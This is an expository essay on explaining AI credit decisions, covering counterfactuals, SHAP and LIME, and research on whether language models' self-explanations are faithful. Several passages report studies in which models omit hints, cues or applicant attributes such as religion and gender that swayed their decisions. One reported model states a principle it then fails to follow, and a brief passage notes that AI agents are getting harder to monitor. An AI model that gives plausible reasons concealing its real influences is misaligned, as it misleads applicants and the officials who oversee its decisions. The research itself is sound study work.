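In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted to help people act on a model's decisions without having to explain its internal logic to them. In their example, someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

To train a model, a program holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's parameters until the outputs fit. Counterfactual search reverses this: the program holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the applicant until the output changes. It solves

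$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where *x′* is the altered applicant, *y′* is the output she wants and *d* is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one. The program finds the best *x′* for a given λ, raises λ so that missing the target costs more, and repeats this until the output is close enough. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, which the bank could offer as alternatives.

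Much depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical applicant lies from the median on input *k*. Dividing by it puts pounds and numbers of credit cards on a common scale. The measure also favours changing few inputs, which keeps the explanation short. But if the deviation is £10,000 for income and 1 for cards, a rise of £15,000 counts as 1.5 and cancelling two cards counts as 2. The search would then recommend the pay rise, though most people would find it much easier to cancel the cards. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one, and recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

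They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance test score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With an unscaled measure of distance, the explanation was that this student would get an average prediction with a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and a test score of 20.6. With the scaled measure, the student would get one with the same 2.7 grade average and a test score of 34.9.

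Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out another weakness of the programs used in practice. These programs find a nearby point with a different decision, but not necessarily the nearest one, so the applicant learns only about that one altered applicant. If a program guaranteed the nearest counterfactual, she would also know that everyone closer to her gets the same decision as she does.

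### The missing correct answer

None of these calculations includes whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. The Shapley shares are −0.175 and −0.125 whether 0.20 was a good estimate or a bad one, so the attribution cannot show whether the refusal was right. Wachter and colleagues say something similar about counterfactuals, which describe only the beliefs behind a decision, and these beliefs "need not reflect reality".

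Readers can, however, also use their own knowledge. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances. A reader would expect the opposite, so the model seems to have made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even if the reader's common sense is correct and LIME's formula fits well enough, the conflict shows only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere among applications similar to the applicant's. The estimate for her own application may still be right.

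Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions which almost guarantee the decision. In the case of counterfactuals, if two almost identical applicants get different decisions and ought to get the same one, at least one decision is wrong, but perhaps the bank should have refused both. Freiesleben and colleagues consider evidence that a model has erred somewhere too weak a ground for overturning a decision, since most predictive models do, and they propose other kinds of evidence for appeals. Their theorems do not cover SHAP, but the sum in the worked example has the same gap.

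### Whether the methods agree

An explanation might accurately describe how a model reached a decision, even if it can't show whether the decision was right. This accuracy is hard to test on a black-box model because nobody knows the true reasons for its decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on simple models that they could read, which used at most ten features in any one case. LIME identified more than 90% of those features. This result is encouraging, but it comes from models that people can understand without LIME.

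With more complex models, researchers can check whether different methods give the same explanation. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing in one explanation and against refusing in another.

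Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets. One of their measures is the proportion of top features that two explanations share, and a stricter one counts only shared features that have the same rank in both. If two lists of five features have three in common but only one at the same rank, they score 0.6 on the first measure and 0.2 on the second.

One of the data sets came from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Methods tended to disagree more on German credit data, which has twenty features compared with seven for COMPAS. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation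 of 0.90, but two other methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues asked people who worked with explanation methods how they would settle disagreements between the methods. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. LIME estimates how the score would change if the applicant's details were slightly different, while SHAP divides the difference between her score and the average among the inputs, so they can rank the inputs differently. A specialist may know this, but the applicant reads "the main reason was your debt" in either case, and the letter probably does not specify what the bank's program calculated. Later research has not found a method that banks could adopt as the standard. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), whose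 benchmark included credit data, found that no single attribution method was best in all conditions.

### Whether the explanation depends on the model

A description of a model has to look different for a different model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps meet this requirement. Saliency maps are feature attributions for images, which highlight the parts of a picture, such as a medical scan, that supposedly mattered most.

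In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and made the maps again. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorising, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on medical scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

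Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when the network had lost everything it had learned. Other methods were harder to judge. Integrated Gradients, for example, still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network was random, although the numbers behind the map had changed. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and contains no trained model. A clinician might well find such a map convincing if it highlighted the outline of a tumour.

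Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, report that importance scores depend on how prominent a feature is in the input rather than how much information it carries about the task. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, studied tables of personal data rather than images. For people in four data sets, they generated realistic records with slightly different details, and found that these small changes could greatly alter the SHAP shares. Some change is unavoidable, since the shares must add up to the new output. But if a trivial difference between two applicants gives them different main reasons, neither learns much about how the model treats people like them.

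### What the mathematics rules out

Better software might fix some of these failures, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, argues that it cannot fix others. The theorems concern methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the shares add up to the whole gap, and linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

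When a model has only one input, that input's Shapley share is the model's output minus its average output. Suppose two models each score an applicant on income alone, and both give her 0.20 against an average of 0.50. Income's share is then 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 in both. But a slightly higher income would raise her score in one model and lower it in the other, where the score dips just above her current income. She therefore can't learn from the attribution whether a small pay rise would help.

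Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. If a type of model is flexible enough, then for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model of that type has both. A test that uses only the attribution to decide between such models can do no better than guessing. The theorem shows that nobody can rule out a misleading attribution from the attribution alone, but it does not imply that attributions for real models are usually misleading. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that feature attribution can fail even for extremely simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and shows that attributing the output to groups of inputs can avoid this.

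Günther and colleagues instead ask how much an explanation adds to what the reader already knew. They start with every model the reader thinks possible that gives the applicant her actual score, then remove those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, where complexity means how well the models in a set can fit random labels.

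Under this definition, a perfectly faithful explanation can still be uninformative. For example, somebody could "explain" a score of 0.62 by repeating that it is 0.62, but that rules out no models.

A reader who knows that the model is linear can work out the whole model from its score and slope at one point. If the model can have tiny, steep ripples, the slope at one point may describe only a ripple. Günther and colleagues prove that slopes and counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative when it could be any decision tree. They conclude that these methods give the reader no tangible information about complex models such as the bank's random forest, although complex models most need explaining.

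A model trained on real data may be less erratic than the worst model in its class, in which case an explanation of its decisions can be informative. SHAP becomes informative for shallow decision trees, and counterfactuals become informative if the score can't change too quickly from one applicant to the next. An explanation can also become informative if the developer vouches that it holds throughout the area around the applicant. But the applicant can't know that the model is this well behaved unless the developer tells her, and then she is relying on the developer's word as well as on the explanation.

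Even a faithful explanation can depend on an arbitrary choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that both SHAP and LIME gave systematically different attributions for tree-based, linear and neural models that made identical predictions. The paper calls this the "Explanation Lottery". If the bank had used a logistic regression that also refused the applicant, she might have received different reasons. Both sets of reasons could be accurate, but her letter would describe the model the bank happened to pick and might reveal little about her creditworthiness.

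### Who chooses the explanation

By this point the bank has chosen the type of model, the explanation method, LIME's width, SHAP's reference group, and the measure of distance for counterfactuals. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, such as a company and doctors improving a diagnostic tool together, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. In a cooperative situation, everybody wants the most accurate explanation. But a bank that expects a complaint has an incentive to pick the explanation that is hardest to challenge, and it can do this without lying because these choices give it several defensible explanations.

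Some explainers may go further, and researchers have shown repeatedly that people can make explanations that hide a model's bias.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that outside examiners can solve the problem by checking the explanations. At best, an examiner can verify that an explanation is consistent with the decision, but many different explanations would be. An examiner with enough access to the model to check more than this could test its decisions directly and would hardly need the explanations. A regulator could limit the bank's freedom by prescribing one method and its settings, but would have to justify that choice when no method is best in every case. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give this discretion to the operator of a black box should forbid the black box and require a model that people can read.

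### What the methods are good for

The same methods can help specialists find faults in a model. Afroogh and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of the field, accept that these methods help with debugging.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism class. On new web pages about the same subjects, the program's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned-up data scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the new pages. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning could generally tell from the explanations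 that this second version was better, despite its lower score on the original test.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow. The students judged the same pictures both times, so a second look may account for some of the change. The researchers had also planted an unusually obvious fault. Krishna and colleagues cite other research in which data scientists misunderstood explanation tools and could not debug effectively with them.

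Counterfactuals can also expose faults. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white as well as their test score, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

An explanation used for debugging doesn't need to be as accurate as one in a loan refusal letter, because a developer can test it. If she suspects that a model identifies wolves by the snow in the picture, she can try it on pictures of wolves on grass. A misleading explanation wastes an afternoon of her time. A loan applicant can't run such a test, so she has to rely on the explanation she is given. Whether explanations help officials tell right outputs from wrong ones is a separate question.

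### Models that people can read from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop using post-hoc explanations of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She has described such explanations as "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues). She wants institutions to use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or points systems. The bank would then not have to choose a reference group or distance measure.

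The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets, and Krishna and colleagues write that deep neural networks often do better than simpler models. Both papers state this as background and do not measure the difference. Rudin replies that for tables of meaningful inputs, such as loan applications, the difference is often negligible once the data is well prepared. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrests in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS.

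The two sides may be thinking of different problems, since hardly anybody proposes to recognise tumours with a points system. For lending, there is also a general reason to expect that a readable model may be only slightly less accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues describe how the same data usually support many models that perform almost equally well, and note that interpretability can be a legitimate reason for choosing between them. If one of those models is readable, the bank can use it and lose almost no accuracy, but it has to look for one and may not find it. Test results can also be a misleading measure of lost accuracy, because the version of the newsgroup program that did worse on the test did much better on new pages.

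Readable models also have problems. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes when the model was supposedly interpretable. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* studied decisions made by fully readable rules and found that written explanations of them still failed. If an application breaks two independent rules and the refusal letter mentions only one, the applicant can fix that one and be refused again. A points system can also give a perfectly faithful explanation of a bad decision, because the points contain no more information about whether the applicant would have repaid than the Shapley sum does.

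Until recently, there was almost no choice between readable and unreadable language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that standard training optimises only for prediction, so nothing ties the model's output to variables that could explain it. The paper proposes building that link during training. With a standard model, analysts can still try to trace an output afterwards to words in the prompt, concepts inside the model or examples in its training data, but the training does not guarantee that they will succeed. A loan officer who pastes an application into an ordinary chatbot has no such guarantee either, and usually sees only the reasons that the chatbot itself writes.

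## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

When the loan officer asks a chatbot for a recommendation with reasons, the same process produces both. No separate program, such as LIME or SHAP, examines the model afterwards. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given all the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Once it has produced "I recommend refusal because", it continues with words that are likely to follow the application, the officer's request and the word "refusal". Its training text presumably included many accounts of why lenders turn people down, so it could write a sensible reason for this refusal whatever had led to it.

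In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that such text is unlikely to reflect real introspection, because the model generates it in the same way as the prediction and has no information about how that prediction arose. They add that asking for reasons may itself change the recommendation the officer gets.

Their description of the process is right, but the model's reasons may still contain information about the decision. The parameters that made the applicant's debts count against her also affect what the model writes about her debts. In most current language models, the calculation for each new word also uses internal values stored from earlier words, including those that led to "refusal". A self-explanation could therefore correlate with the computation behind the decision, though it isn't a direct record of it. Researchers test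 how closely the two match by changing the model's input and checking whether its decisions change as its stated reasons imply they should.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

The classic demonstration is Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to prompts to steer models towards a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thought that answer was correct. The models' answers shifted towards the one suggested, but their step-by-step reasoning could justify it on other grounds without mentioning the cue.

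Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out their working at length, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Because each word depends on the words before it, the trace can influence the answer, while a justification written afterwards cannot. The trace might therefore be a better record of how the model reached its answer. But researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that reasoning models also often used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in the trace.

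*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that arise naturally, without a planted hint, in decisions about loans, job interviews and university places. The loan task used 2,500 invented applications. A language model suggested attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of an application for each, one with the attribute and one without. The model being tested then decided on both versions and gave its reasoning. If adding the attribute changed the decision significantly more often in one direction than in the other, the attribute was influencing the decisions. The researchers called the influence unverbalized if the reasoning cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision had changed.

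One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, and the stated reason was that the applicant's debts were too high for his income. It approved the other, and the stated reason was that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio of debt to income. Neither response gave religion as a factor. Across all the applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The rejected applicant would have received a plausible reason based on correct figures, and he could have discovered the problem only by seeing the other version.

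Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models and found that every one was influenced by factors it did not mention. In the loan task, three models favoured applicants with better English, two favoured a formal tone and five favoured women. The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, so in most cases the attribute made no difference. Some of these effects may have other causes, because rewriting an application to change one attribute can change something else too. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed attributes for that reason and acknowledge that they may have missed some flawed ones.

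Training a model to reason did not seem to help. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, left as many influences on its loan decisions unmentioned as a similar model without such training. Mentioning an attribute is not enough either. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, and in loan cases it sometimes described them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study counted this disclaimer as mentioning the attribute, but the disclaimer is also generated text and does not show that the attribute had no effect.

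To check their method, the researchers instructed a model to secretly favour certain attributes, and the method detected 85% of these cases. A bank that writes the chatbot's instructions could also make it favour certain attributes without telling applicants.

Organisations that use AI agents often have a second AI system read the agents' reasoning and actions to catch misbehaviour. But several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

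### Predicting a model from its reasons

Hidden-cue tests can show that an explanation left something out, but not how much useful information it contains. They also work less well on newer models, which are influenced by planted cues less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a different test, based on the idea that if an explanation describes how a model decides, somebody who reads it should be better at predicting the model's decisions in similar cases.

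The test works as follows:

1. The model under test receives a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer with an explanation.
2. The researchers take a similar case from the same data set, differing in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original case, the answer and the new case, and predicts what the tested model will answer. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
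4. The tested model answers the new case, and the researchers score both predictions.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven data sets. The data sets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

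A predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the improvement by the largest one possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Suppose the explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%. The predictor now makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases instead of 30, so the gain is (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or about 33%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, zero would mean that the explanations left accuracy unchanged, and a negative gain would mean that they made predictions worse. Because the gain is a net figure, explanations that correct 15 predictions and spoil 5 have the same gain as explanations that correct 10 and spoil none.

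Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 11% to 37%. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gains varied widely by subject, averaging 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, and some combinations of model and data set showed no detectable gain. Using reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusions.

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped just as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better for all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models.

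This result is evidence that a model has some special information about its own decisions. But an outsider that knew only the question and the answer could provide roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The predictors probably learned mostly why a language model might give that answer, rather than anything specific to the model that gave it.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was highest for the smallest models, but it was still 6% to 8% for several of the leading ones.

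In one of the driving dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. The stated principle still required the car to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. A reader who saw only the first answer would see a reasonable principle unrelated to gender and have no reason to doubt it.

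Hidden preferences of this kind did not cause most of the misleading explanations. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers think the models mainly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant features. They also caution that the gain is an average, which may be too weak a guarantee where safety is critical, and that their tests gave models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

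### What a human reader gets from them

All the predictors were language models. The gains show that the information is in the text, but a loan officer or applicant might not extract it. An officer who could predict the chatbot's recommendations still would not know from that whether they were right, because even a faithful explanation can describe a bad decision.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by the formula above. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

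The study was small and used an older model and different questions, so its 5% isn't directly comparable with the 11% to 37% for machine predictors. But it also had a language model do the same task as the human participants, and the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. A model's performance is therefore a poor guide to what people will learn from an explanation.

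Participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would class police work as dangerous.

### Asking what would have changed the decision

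The officer could also ask the chatbot what changes would have led it to recommend approval. Its reply would look like the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but no program would have searched for the point where the decision changes.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked such replies against what the models did. They used tasks with so few possible inputs that they could test each model on all of them. One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, and it had 1,920 possible combinations. The researchers therefore knew exactly where each model's decision changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that its decision would be different, and gave it the altered case in a new conversation.

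The alterations nearly always changed the decision, but they were usually much larger than necessary. In a task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 had to alter houses so that it would value them above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, it set every feature to its maximum. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. In the income task, the average share of alterations that changed the decision fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest effective change more than 32% of the time on any task.

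Inconsistent decisions could not explain these failures. For one model, the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, and 91.4% of the alterations that had originally failed still failed under every rewording.

"You would need to earn £200,000 and have no debts" is probably true but no use to the applicant. "You would need to earn £2,000 more" would give her a realistic way to get approved if it were true, but she might well earn the extra £2,000, apply again and be refused again.

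*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found better results for larger models. Ten models were asked to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classifications would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The 2025 study found no clear relationship between success and general ability, possibly because it did not include very small models. Its tasks also required models to find a numerical threshold, such as the income at which a loan becomes acceptable. This is harder than turning a bad review into a good one, which a model can often do by replacing a few words.

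Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing the text. The models then more often edited words that people had marked as important, but the edits changed the models' decisions less often. The prompt therefore made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. An official who saw only the edits would probably have thought them an improvement.

### Supplying what was missing

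Lenders often refuse people because something is missing from their file, such as proof of income. Language models also give reasons of this kind, which are unusually easy to test because anyone can supply the missing item and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on six fairly small open models. The "candidates" were answer options in a quiz, each with a short profile. After choosing an option, the model had to name one it had ruled out and say what was missing from that option's profile.

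One question was which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose one of them and ruled out another option, a 1921 film called *The Hole in the Wall*, because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010. This was false, but the model had objected only that the information was missing. When he asked again, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence as its reason. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season, the model kept its original answer.

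Over many questions, the results were mixed. With three models and four options per question, in 25 cases only the missing fact drew the model to the edited option, and in 7 cases only the irrelevant sentence did. This difference was statistically significant even after correcting for the study's twelve comparisons. The figures were 32 and 15 with six options, and 10 and 6 with three other models, but neither difference was significant after the correction.

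Models usually kept their original choice even after receiving the missing fact. Adding a missing date made the model switch in only 59 of 594 questions about the order of dates. That alone does not prove the stated reasons false, because an option can have more than one flaw.

In the clearest result, with six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile of the option the model had ruled out (36 cases) than to one the model had not mentioned (9 cases). This effect did not depend on the content of the model's reasons. The option a model names may simply be its second choice, which almost any change could move into first place. The sentences that supplied the missing fact also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, which may account for some of their effect. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons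 caused the original decisions.

In about 32% of the specific complaints, the fact the model flagged as missing was in the profile. This simpler finding may be more useful to officials, because they can catch such errors without understanding the model. If a chatbot flags a payslip as missing from an application, the officer can check the file.

People's explanations of their own choices can also be unreliable. Rastogi cites an experiment in which researchers asked people to choose between photos of faces, then handed them the one they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

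### Training models to disclose what swayed them

Developers normally train models to give good answers and helpful explanations, not to report accurately what influenced their answers. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to train models to report these influences accurately. For example, a model might read that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researchers insert "secretly" and the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention "secretly".

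During training, the model received a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not changed it. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so the model could not do well by always or never mentioning them.

The researchers scored the explanations by the correlation between whether an insertion had changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The scores were close to zero before training, but afterwards the two models scored 0.54 and 0.40 for random words, and up to 0.66 for remarks such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". If a model mentions half of the insertions, a score of 0.66 means its explanations are right about whether the insertion changed the answer in 83% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

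In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, but they still failed to mention the insertions when explaining their decisions. A model that leaves an influence out of its explanation may therefore still be able to report it when asked directly.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, one model scored 0.18 on remarks about other people's opinions, but the other model did not show this transfer. Training on the remarks did not help with random words. This is a serious limitation for a bank, because it most needs to know about the influences that nobody thought to include in the training.

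There are other reasons for caution. The explanations became shorter, especially when they did not mention an insertion, so they may give an official less context. Both models had only about eight billion parameters. The researchers did not measure whether training made the models' answers worse. Before training, they determined which insertions affected the models' decisions, but they did not check again as the models changed. The improved scores may therefore partly reflect changes in the decisions rather than better reporting.

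### What an official may infer

The chatbot has written, "I recommend refusal because the applicant's existing commitments are high for her income." The loan officer can check this against the file, and will either find a mistake or learn something about the application that he may have overlooked. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using self-explanations in this way, as arguments for a person to evaluate rather than as accounts of what happened inside the model.

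He can also tentatively guess that the chatbot will be hard on other applicants with large commitments. The results with machine predictors support such guesses on average, though after reading a clear explanation he may overestimate how well he can make them.

He cannot infer that the commitments determined the decision, or that her religion, the quality of her English or the tone of her letter had no influence. He also cannot conclude from a good argument for refusal that refusal was the better choice, since Claude Sonnet 4 produced a reasonable argument for each outcome from the same finances. He could ask the chatbot for the best case for approval and compare the two. But only tests on many paired applications would show whether it treats similar people differently, and the bank would have to run them.

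The same limits apply to what he writes to the applicant. If he weighs her commitments himself and refuses the loan because of them, he can honestly give them as the reason. If he only follows the recommendation, he should not, because he cannot know from the chatbot's paragraph whether her commitments were the reason for it.

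## Do explanations help people tell correct AI advice from wrong advice?

A loan officer who gets a risk score or a chatbot's recommendation has to decide whether to follow it in that case. Researchers usually study such decisions by having people answer a question alone, then answer again after seeing an AI's advice. Only some participants also see an explanation. Explanations help people judge the advice only if they widen the gap between how often people switch to correct advice and how often they switch to wrong advice.

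### Early results that looked better than they were

By 2020, several papers had reported that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. When an AI is that much better than its users, even an uninformative explanation will raise their accuracy if it makes them agree with the AI more often.

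Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that participants could not do much better just by following the AI. The 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually the text with the most important words, according to LIME, highlighted.

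On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw highlights scored 88%. Results on the other two tasks were similar. For the beer reviews, explanations written by a human expert did not help significantly more than the automatic ones.

These averages hid two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI's answer was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they also made people less accurate when it was wrong. For example, a review might open with praise and end in disappointment. If the AI calls it positive and highlights the opening, a busy reader may not read the rest.

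The book reviews were an exception, since explanations of the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate on the reviews it got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the AI's mistakes and became warier of it.

As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the best evidence for the other answer as well when the AI had low confidence. People then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers, but their final accuracy did not improve, perhaps because doubting the AI helps little when people don't know the right answer themselves.

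### Making people think before they see the advice

Another remedy changes when people see the AI's advice or explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think for themselves, for instance by having them answer before seeing the AI's advice or wait for an explanation. These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing explanations.

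Cognitive forcing had drawbacks, though. It helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that it also made people follow correct advice less often, and that people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank that chose its software by asking loan officers which version they preferred might therefore choose the wrong one.

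### A text that persuades either way

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, used the two-step experiment with a task quite similar to lending. Participants looked at the grades, family background and debts of 15 Portuguese university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. One group saw only its predictions. The others also saw a feature attribution, with the same information shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

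Accuracy among the 283 people in the analysis rose from 65.5% on first answers to 72.3% on final answers, but participants could have done about as well by copying the AI every time.

The cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer are more informative. With only two possible answers, one of them had to be right. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 48% of these cases when it was right and in 34% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. It varied a great deal with the format and with whether people had experience with AI:

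| Participants | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including those without explanations | 48% | 34% | 1.4 |
| Text explanation, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 1.05 |
| Text explanation, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 1.4 |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% | 0.9 |

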